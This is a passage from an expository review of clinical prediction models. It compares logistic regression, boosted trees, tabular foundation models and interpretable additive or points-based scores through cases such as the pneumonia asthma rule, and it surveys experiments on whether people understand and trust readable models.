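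The models differed far more in calibration than in ranking because of how the conventional ones were trained. Only 5.7% of respondents had had a heart attack, so the researchers gave these cases extra weight when training those models, a common practice with rare outcomes. Giving both groups equal total weight hardly changes the AUC, but it multiplies the predicted odds by 94.3/5.7, or about 17. A person whose true risk is 5.7% then gets a predicted risk of 50%, and a true risk of 2% becomes 25%.

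The weighted models' predictions were off by an average of 23 to 29 percentage points. Refitting without weights reduced the average error to 0.3 points for the explainable boosting machine and 0.2 for CatBoost. The two foundation models, which the researchers also used without weights, were off by about one point. They were much better calibrated than the weighted models, but no better than the refitted ones.

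### Tabular foundation models

A conventional model learns only from data on the problem it is meant to solve. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many simulated tables. A hospital supplies the predictors and outcomes of its past patients, along with a new patient's predictors, and the network returns the new patient's risk in a single pass. It does not estimate weights for the hospital's data, so there are no odds ratios to inspect.

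*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that version 2 of TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Version 3 accepts up to a million cases. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, October 2026) reports tests of eight such models on 171 datasets, of which eight were clinical. One of the models, TabFM, ranked cases better than carefully tuned boosted trees, though boosted trees remain highly competitive. TabFM kept its lead when the researchers replaced half of its layers with a simple linear calculation. Across all eight models, this replacement lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002, so much of their size seems unnecessary for these tasks.

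Real data record whether a patient had the event but not the patient's true risk, so it is hard to check whether the risks from these models are also correct. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients from known formulas, and registered the rules for judging the models before the main run.

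Ebrahim compared three foundation models with a penalized logistic regression that stays stable when events are few and makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate. The comparison covered 48 scenarios with eight predictors, samples of 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 patients, and event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%. In some scenarios the true risk followed the regression's assumptions, while in others it involved curved effects, interactions or a differently shaped link between predictors and risk.

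The main measure was roughly the average distance between a patient's predicted and true risk. Ebrahim called two models equivalent if the difference in this error was clearly less than one percentage point, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%.

| Foundation model | Equivalent to regression | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
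| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The foundation models beat the regression only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. That is far too few for eight predictors, and the regression's predictions were much too extreme. The foundation models were trained on many other tables, so they are less likely to estimate a strong effect from a coincidence among six patients.

The definition of "equivalent" was so broad that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a model that predicted every patient's true risk exactly counted only as equivalent to regression. Still, the actual errors were often similar. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the average error was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for regression and about 0.7 for TabPFN-3.5.

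TabICLv2's four losses occurred with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, apparently because of a setting that its developers had fixed. The program divides the log-odds by 0.9 before converting them to a probability, which pushes every predicted risk away from 50%. For example, a risk of 3% has log-odds of −3.48, which become −3.86, or a risk of 2.1%. In the simulation, the average predicted risk was about 2.4% when the true rate was 3%. At an event rate of 10%, changing the setting to 1 removed much of the error.

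The 48 scenarios all had a similar structure, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors and roughly 150 to 4,000 patients. The foundation models did better on these. Their calibration error was lower than the regression's by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of designs, depending on the model, and higher by that much in none. Most of the gains came in small samples with many predictors. A statistical summary of these designs predicted small losses for the foundation models at 3,000 patients. Still, the random designs give a developer with 200 patients and 25 predictors more reason to try a foundation model than the fixed scenarios do, though collecting more patients would help either method.

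With either approach, 3,000 patients were not reliably enough to produce an adequately calibrated model. Ebrahim counted a model as adequately calibrated if its average predicted risk was nearly right and its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, with a similar limit on the intercept. At event rates of 10% and 30%, regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples of 3,000. At an event rate of 3%, they met it in only 35% to 50%. The calculation by Riley and colleagues gave recommended sample sizes of only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. It is designed to achieve an expected slope of about 0.9, which is the lower limit of Ebrahim's range, so many models developed on samples of the recommended size will have slopes outside that range.

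Ebrahim then tested the models on four real clinical datasets, but these results are exploratory. With data from 200 patients in a stroke trial, TabPFN-3.5 predicted death with a calibration error 2.4 percentage points lower than regression. With 3,000 patients, the difference almost vanished. When the event rate differed between the development and test patients, every model performed badly. In one stroke comparison, the rate of death or dependency fell from 80% to 55%, and the predicted risks were off by an average of 20 to 22 points. The Leeds program had the same problem when it moved to hospitals with different patients.

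Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced that error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. Recalibration on only 100 patients helped less, and in the simulations it usually made calibration worse. Even 500 patients increased the error when the original model had been fitted to 3,000 patients from the same population, because the smaller sample added more error than it removed. Recalibration is therefore most useful when a model is used on a different population or when its original sample was small.

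### Where opaque models are clearly better

Nearly all these comparisons concern tables with one row per patient and a modest number of meaningful columns. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that made predictions for individual images or signals, and studies of data with very many variables. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for medical images and free text, and they also count signals such as a raw ECG recording among its strengths.

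This is because a single input in such data means almost nothing on its own. A photograph of a mole may contain a million pixels, and the pixel at a given position can show the mole in one picture and healthy skin in the next, so no fixed weight in a logistic regression would be right for both. A neural network can learn to recognize edges and textures wherever they occur. The traditional alternative is to have people or software turn the image into measurements first, as in the breast samples. Regression then works well if someone already knows what to measure.

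Hu and colleagues explain why flexible models have less to gain on ordinary clinical tables. These tables tend to be small or moderate in size and noisy, with few predictors, mostly straight-line effects and a yes-or-no outcome. Doctors have also often chosen to record findings that they already know to be informative. A flexible model has more to gain when there are many predictors, repeated measurements over time, or strong interactions that nobody anticipated.

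The gain from finding an interaction can be large, as in the earlier example of a drug that harms carriers of a gene variant but protects everyone else. Neither the drug nor the variant changes the average risk by itself, so a logistic regression without an interaction term gives everyone a risk of 20% and has an AUC of 0.5. A model that finds the interaction gives risks of 30% and 10% and has an AUC of 0.66.

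A researcher who suspected this interaction could add it to the regression, but 30 predictors form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many to consider one by one. Boosted trees or a neural network can search them if there is enough data to tell real interactions from chance. Cannistraci and Vogt saw a similar effect when they cut foundation models to a single layer. Most of the models usually lost little AUC, but the largest average loss, 0.128, was on a puzzle whose answer depends on a logical rule about its features.

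A large sample does not help a model if there are no important interactions to find. The heart-attack survey covered more than 440,000 people, ample data for CatBoost and the neural network to detect such interactions, but both still ranked people barely better than a logistic regression did.

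## The argument over opaque models and the newer interpretable ones, from 2015

When two models rank patients almost equally well, a hospital can choose between them on other grounds. The best-known argument for choosing the interpretable one comes from a 1990s pneumonia project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes.

### The asthma rule

About one in ten patients admitted to American hospitals with pneumonia died. Many of the others could have taken antibiotics at home, which is cheaper and avoids the risks of a hospital stay. A team centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted a model to identify these low-risk patients. It had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 predictors for each patient, and tried eight methods, including logistic regression, naive Bayes, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules.

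*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules labelled patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood low-risk, and another labelled anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 high-risk. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. When the researchers counted a death in that group as 30 times as bad as a needless high-risk label, the rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

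On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would deny asthmatic patients the care that was keeping them alive.

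Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5% die after intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% and the 11%. A logistic regression with asthma as its only predictor would give it a coefficient of

ln[(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.11 / 0.89)] = −0.85.

The model's predicted risks would be perfectly calibrated for patients in hospital but 15 percentage points too low for an asthmatic patient about to be sent home.

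The researchers knew in general terms that this could happen, because their database held only patients who had been in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that they had to assume a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for asthma.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could fix that fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but it was more worried about similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore decided to use only models it could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers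 risk, but the mistake was a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

The team found the asthma pattern in the readable rules and only inferred that the network shared it. Later accounts often simplify this. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, write that a black-box model learned the pattern.

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably sacrificed less accuracy than is usually suggested. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the outcome included severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. In that study, logistic regression reached 0.83 when trained on 800 patients but 0.77 when trained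 on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. Naive Bayes and the rule learner both reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02.

### One curve per predictor

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of generalized additive model:

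log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each *f* of one predictor is a curve that can take any shape, and each *f* of two predictors is a grid showing their joint effect. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is the best-known software for fitting such models.

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, explain how the program builds the curves. It starts by giving every patient the average risk. It then grows a very small tree that uses only the first predictor to reduce the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that predictor's curve. It does the same for each of the other predictors in turn, and repeats the cycle for many rounds. Afterwards it looks for pairs of predictors whose joint effect explains some of the remaining errors. It repeats the whole procedure on different samples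 of the patients and averages the results. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and a prediction is the sum of one number from each.

For the admission form with two boxes for the same ECG, fitting the two boxes in turn, in small steps, would divide the effect of an ECG change about equally between them. The predicted risks would be right, but each box's curve would show only about half of that effect.

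The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 grids. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of the difference seems to come from the shape of the curves, because the AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers divided age and the other measurements into the bands the regression used.

Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get care earlier and get more of it. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led them to discover that no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The age curve was flat up to 50, rose steeply from the late sixties and had small jumps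 at 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, but either could be due to chance in the sample.

In this model, cancer raised the risk and asthma lowered it, and both effects were real associations in the data. A reader could recognize that only the asthma effect would mislead a doctor by knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat asthmatic patients differently. Correcting the model also requires outside knowledge. Deleting the asthma curve treats these patients as average, which still understates their risk, and developers cannot estimate the right figure from the records because they include no asthmatic patients treated at home. Deleting the curve from the finished model is still safer than removing asthma from the data and refitting, because wheezing and chronic lung disease would then take over some of its weight, as correlated predictors can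 when developers remove race from a calculator.

Models of this kind are decomposable, but they soon become too large for a person to simulate. In a second example, Caruana and colleagues predicted which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days. They trained the model on 195,901 patients with 3,956 predictors, and it had 4,456 terms. That is too many curves for a doctor to read, so they proposed showing the doctor the terms that contribute most to each patient's prediction.

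For one patient the predicted risk was 93%. The six largest terms, mostly counts of earlier hospital stays, added 1.49 to the log-odds. Going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.95, so the six terms account for less than a third of it. Each number in the list is exactly what the model used, unlike SHAP values for an opaque model, but most of the rest of the calculation is in terms that the doctor does not see.

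### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Caruana's team had declined to use one particular neural network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* extends that caution to high-stakes decisions in general. Rudin's first premise is that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful predictors. The comparisons of clinical models largely support this.

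The second premise is that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the opaque model for every patient, it would be a readable model that the hospital could use instead of the original. An explanation that matches for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different predictors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so their model could have used race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never used it.

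This premise is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model, as ProPublica's did. A method such as SHAP is not meant to replace the model, and the amounts it assigns to the inputs add up correctly. Rudin suggests calling the results of such methods summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

The third premise is that many models usually fit a finite set of patients almost equally well, while giving different predictions for individual patients. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple, readable model.

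The pneumonia data fit this description well. Over the range that Cooper and colleagues examined in 1997, the error rates of their eight models were all within one percentage point of each other. One model had nine variables and ten parameters, while the neural network had about 600 parameters. They also calculated that a future study would need from about 27,000 to 2.6 million patients to show that logistic regression really differed from the other models.

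As Rudin acknowledges, this argument is about likelihood, so it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem. Finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time. For images, Rudin points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples, and reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary networks. Users still have to accept that the patches of feathers the network matches are alike.

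Rudin adds practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. Also, a doctor with information the model doesn't use, such as how ill the patient looks, cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for a model that is interpretable by design. She suggests a legal rule against using a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

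Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a readable model is probably available. Every model in the pneumonia project learned from the same records, so a simple one could contain the asthma error as easily as a complex one. A readable model helps only if somebody reads it and recognizes the mistake.

### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medicine does not normally require an explanation of why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. They use these drugs because trials have shown what they do, whereas convincing theories have often led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London warns that insisting on explanations may lead medicine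 to prefer a plausible story to a reliable result. He argues that medicine should instead demand evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

By that standard, the pneumonia network was not ready either. It was meant for choosing patients to treat at home, but the team had tested it on predicting deaths among patients in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a suitable trial, which would give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

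Such a trial could easily have missed the asthma problem. Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients, 50 of them asthmatic, and in one arm the model leads doctors to send 25 of the asthmatic patients home. With the invented risks used earlier, that causes about four extra deaths. At a death rate of 11%, each arm would have about 110 deaths anyway, and chance alone would produce a difference of 14 or more in about a third of trials. A much larger trial might reveal the harm if asthmatic patients were analyzed separately, but somebody would first have to suspect it. Drug trials have the same weakness with small groups of patients, so this is a reason to add inspection to London's standard rather than abandon it.

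In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam mainly criticized post hoc explanations. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows which region influenced a neural network, but not which features of that region mattered. A doctor who sees the right part of the lung highlighted will tend to assume the network had a good reason and trust the result. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that such explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They share Rudin's doubts about explaining black boxes but draw a different conclusion, that thorough validation on varied groups of patients protects people better than these explanations do.

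The pneumonia case shows a limit of validation. If the team had tested the network at a new hospital that also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, the result would have confirmed the dangerous pattern. A corrected model would probably have scored slightly worse than the faulty one, because asthmatic patients survived in the test records too. Caruana (2017) made the same point in a lecture with an imaginary model trained on a million patients, arguing that an AUC of 0.95 on test data would not make it safe until an expert could understand and edit it.

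Reading a model is not a dependable safeguard either. The team in the 1990s had readable models but still overlooked the misleading effects of chronic lung disease and chest pain. Readers notice an effect when it contradicts what they already believe. If poor data had made a harmless condition look dangerous, and doctors already believed it was dangerous, nobody would have questioned its weight. Readers are most likely to miss this kind of error, but validation on the right patients could catch it.

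Post hoc explanations have had some success. A neural network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the lungs. Rudin grants that a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. Such explanations may therefore help developers find faults in a model, even if they are a poor basis for trusting it with a patient.

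Lipton objected that a large linear model may be no easier to follow than a compact neural network, and this applies to the pneumonia regressions. Nobody could work through either regression in their head, because the 1997 one had 20 predictors and nine interaction terms and the 2005 one used 102 variables.

However, finding the asthma error did not require understanding the whole model. In a regression, the effect of asthma is mostly in one coefficient, and a reader can check its sign separately. In the 1997 network, asthma fed into eight intermediate units, and its effect depended on the patient's other findings. Decomposability therefore mattered more here than size.

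Even so, Lipton's warning about reading weights one at a time applies here. The pneumonia data also included the number of diseases each patient had, and asthma counted as one of them. In a model with both predictors, the disease count captures part of the effect of asthma, so the asthma term alone does not give the full difference between a patient with asthma and one without.

A developer can also check a network for this error by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in every patient's record and seeing how the predicted risks change. This is the idea behind the individual conditional expectation plots that Padmanabhan and colleagues describe. Doing this for 46 predictors is quick. The team's fear of unknown patterns would apply mainly to combinations of predictors, since 46 predictors form 1,035 pairs and many more groups of three. An additive model limits the combinations to the few it displays.

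### Whole-number scores found by search

For use at the bedside, a model with 56 curves and grids is too large, and a points score is the usual alternative. But rounding each coefficient separately ignores how the errors combine. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches directly for the best whole numbers. It minimizes

(average misfit per patient) + λ × (number of findings used),

where the misfit is the same likelihood measure that logistic regression uses, and each finding may have between −10 and 10 points. A finding enters the score only if it improves the fit by at least λ.

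The chest-pain regression has an intercept of −3.06 and coefficients of 3.58 and 1.68. Rounding them gives −3, 4 and 2, but a search over whole numbers finds that −3, 3 and 2 fit the 200 patients better.

| Findings | Observed | Rounded (−3, 4, 2) | Searched (−3, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change and sweating | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| ECG change only | 62.5% | 73% | 50% |
| Sweating only | 20% | 27% | 27% |
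| Neither | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Rounding raises both coefficients, so the errors add up in patients with both findings. The search offsets the increase in one coefficient by lowering the other. The earlier score, which gives 2 points for one finding and 1 for the other, fits better than either the rounded or the searched score because each of its points is worth 1.68 on the log-odds scale, while theirs must be worth exactly 1.

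With ten findings there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible scores, so the computer cannot try them all. For each region of possible scores, it first solves an easier version that allows fractions of a point and replaces the curved measure of misfit with flat surfaces beneath it. The solution sets a limit on how well any whole-number score in that region can do. As in the search for optimal trees, the computer discards any region whose limit is worse than the best score found so far. Otherwise it divides the region or adds another surface to tighten the limit. Rudin reports that this takes minutes for a moderate number of variables. A physician who worked with the group on a screening questionnaire for attention deficit disorder had spent months trying to build a score by hand.

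Aaron Struck and colleagues used this method to build the 2HELPS2B score, which they published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2017. It estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure while staff monitor the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Many such seizures cause no visible movement, so only the recording reveals them. The team built the score from more than 5,000 recordings.

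| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns that are one-sided or independent on each side | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The log-odds are the total minus 3. A patient with no points therefore has a risk of about 5%. The risk rises to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for one to five points, and to 95% or more for more than five. A doctor can memorize the score and calculate it without a computer, so it is simulatable in Lipton's strictest sense.

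The score cannot make fine distinctions. Every point multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a finding that really multiplies them by 1.5 must count either as nothing or as far too much. The score also makes only the last step transparent. A specialist first has to look at the EEG and decide whether a pattern is present, and that judgement is hard for anyone outside the specialty to verify and no easier to trace than other human judgements.

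### Opaque models as design tools

Choosing the predictors, curves and interactions for a regression by hand is difficult when there are dozens or hundreds of candidates. An opaque model can suggest them, and the developer can then fit an ordinary regression. Yan tried this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (November 2026). The aim was to predict which of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in the Lothian region of Scotland would have a fall or related injury within a year, and 8,489 of them did.

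Yan trained a random forest adapted to predict when an event happens and used SHAP to find what it relied on. Yan then turned the results into recommendations for a Cox model, a relative of logistic regression that uses a weighted sum of predictors to model how soon an event occurs. The method dropped 15 of 59 predictors. It added curves for the effects of age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and the use of certain diuretics.

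| Cox model | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 candidates, plain | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 candidates, with recommendations | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 candidates, plain | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 candidates, with recommendations | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

The C-index is the counterpart of the AUC for the timing of events. With 59 candidates, it rose by 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007), so the new model ranks about four more pairs of people correctly in every thousand. This gain is real but hardly matters in practice. The benefit is clearer with 409 candidates, where using the recommendations removed more than two thirds of the parameters and made the predicted risks much less extreme. Yan tested the models on a randomly chosen fifth of the same population, so it is not known whether the gains would hold in another region.

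Rudin's second premise largely does not apply to this use of SHAP. A misleading explanation of the forest gives the developer a bad suggestion, but the developer can test the fitted Cox model with and without it. The forest plays no part in the prediction that a doctor receives. The finished model is decomposable, though its 70 parameters are too many for a person to simulate. The choice of variables is somewhat less transparent, because the reason for leaving out a particular drug or disease depends on how an opaque forest behaved.

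Language models can help when there is little training data. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department* (Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports on 266 patients at three hospitals who had fainted. The researchers aimed to distinguish fainting caused by the heart or blood vessels, which can be dangerous, from other kinds, and to predict serious events within 30 days. They trained classification trees on a dataset that language models had augmented.

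They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification. It was 0.57 for the cause and 0.43 for later events. If half the patients had the outcome, a tree would score 0.57 by correctly classifying 79% of those with it and 79% of those without it, and 0.43 if both rates were 72%. This performance is useful but modest, and 266 patients are too few to estimate it precisely.

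Such a tree keeps its simulatability, since a doctor can follow a patient's path through it as easily as through Goldman's, but the risks at the end of the path are harder to check. In an ordinary tree, a risk of 90% may stand for 18 heart attacks among 20 real patients. Once a language model has added to the training data, the count no longer consists only of what happened to patients, and an error in the additions could shape a branch that looks reasonable.

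In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the rules. One part of their system summarizes the training data, and another prompts the language model for existing medical knowledge about each variable and sensible cut-offs. The language model then writes a short Python program, either a branching set of conditions or a points score. It revises the program in small edits based on which patients the program misclassified, and the system keeps every valid version.

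Xu, Yang and colleagues found the programs about as accurate as leading methods on data from UK Biobank and intensive care units. The programs did best when there were few patients or the outcome was rare, presumably because medical knowledge made up for the lack of data. When a hospital replaces one laboratory test with another, the language model can revise the existing rules instead of starting again, and a reviewer can compare the two versions line by line.

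In the pneumonia case, this system might have had an advantage, since a language model's training text describes asthma as dangerous and its first draft could leave out the rule that asthma lowers risk. The patient records, however, show asthmatic patients surviving, so a program that rated them high-risk would appear to make mistakes, and the feedback would favour changing it in later edits. A clinician would still have to read the final version.

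Readers can inspect each program but not the process that produced it. A cut-off of 65 years might come from the patients' data, a guideline or a pattern in the language model's training text, and the code would look the same in every case. The programs also return a class, such as high or low risk, instead of a probability. A hospital that wants to act at a different threshold would need new rules, as the pneumonia team did whenever it changed the penalty for a missed death.

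## Experiments on whether people understand and use these models better, from 2011

The case for readable models rests on the assumption that people will read them and notice what is wrong. Since 2011, researchers have tested parts of this assumption, at first mostly with students and online volunteers and later with clinicians.

The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse, but a change in one need not bring a change in the others. People understand a model if they can work out what it will predict. They trust it if they are willing to follow it. They detect its errors if they reject its wrong predictions. Their decisions are better if their final answers are right more often than they would be without the model.

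### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four ways of writing down a model: decision tables, trees with yes-or-no questions, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules. In a decision table, each case matches exactly one entry, as in the chest-pain table with its four combinations of findings. An oblique rule has a weighted sum in its condition, such as "if 2 × ECG change + sweating is at least 1, keep the patient", which makes it the closest of the four to a points score.

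People gave significantly more accurate, faster and more confident answers with decision tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables the easiest to use. But a table for ten yes-or-no findings must cover 1,024 combinations, and it stays small only if many of them lead to the same answer and can share an entry.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues point out that the participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that they answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. Logical questions, such as checking a statement against the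 model, were also considerably harder than classifying a new case. A doctor applying a tree to a patient therefore has an easier job than a reviewer checking whether the tree contains something like the asthma rule.

Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, produced by three methods that learn trees and three that learn rules. The students judged trees more understandable than rules, but nobody tested whether they could use the models correctly. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that some simple trees got poor ratings because the trees contradicted what the students already knew.

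In their own study, Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people, some of them experts in data analysis, 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 final groups. Respondents had to classify a case, say which of its features would have to change to put it in another class, check a statement, or find an unusual property of a class. How far down the tree they had to read to find the answer mattered most, more than the number of final groups, which is the usual measure of a tree's complexity. This gives some support to Lipton's suggestion of judging a model by the number of steps one prediction takes instead of by its total size. The trees were all small, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

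*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compared classification trees and logistic regression, and included neural networks as a contrast because researchers commonly consider them uninterpretable. Participants worked out by hand what a model would predict, and then what it would predict if one of the inputs changed.

### Whether people prefer the smallest model

Smaller models may lead to fewer mistakes, but the computer scientist Alex Freitas warned against relying on size alone, because experts may reject a model that looks too simple for the problem. For example, a cardiologist might well object that the pruned chest-pain tree, which uses only the ECG, ignores sweating.

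Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested whether people prefer shorter rules. They recruited 390 people online, who made almost 3,000 judgements about rules from four subject areas. Participants showed no sign of preferring shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. Extra conditions can make a rule more convincing even when they don't make it more accurate.

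Fürnkranz and colleagues also distinguish three meanings of "understandable". A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule because it was comprehensible but not justifiable. A long rule full of familiar risk factors may be plausible for the wrong reasons. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were more willing to accept rules whose conditions all pointed in the expected direction, a preference that helps only when the expectation is right.

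### Apartment prices in New York

The most thorough experiments on a clear model were outside medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 laypeople in four experiments to estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

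In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model understood it best, as measured by how accurately they guessed its predictions (p < 0.001). They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the opaque eight-feature version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than the other group's were (p = 0.5). On typical apartments, people with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than people with none, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

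The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results, except that the small difference in stated confidence was no longer significant.

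A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured trust differently. Participants gave an estimate before they had heard of the model and another after seeing its prediction. The weight of advice is

|second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million gives that prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the predictions of the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model. This time, the people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had looked carefully at each apartment before they saw the model.

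Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected it less, but the difference practically disappeared among those who got the message. A similar warning could help in medicine, with software flagging patients who look unlike those in its database.

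In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble predicting the model's output and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The coefficient for the number of rooms was negative because the model already counted bedrooms separately, so more rooms meant a lower predicted price. The researchers think some people may have taken this for a mistake. Clinical regressions with correlated predictors often have coefficients with unexpected signs like this one.

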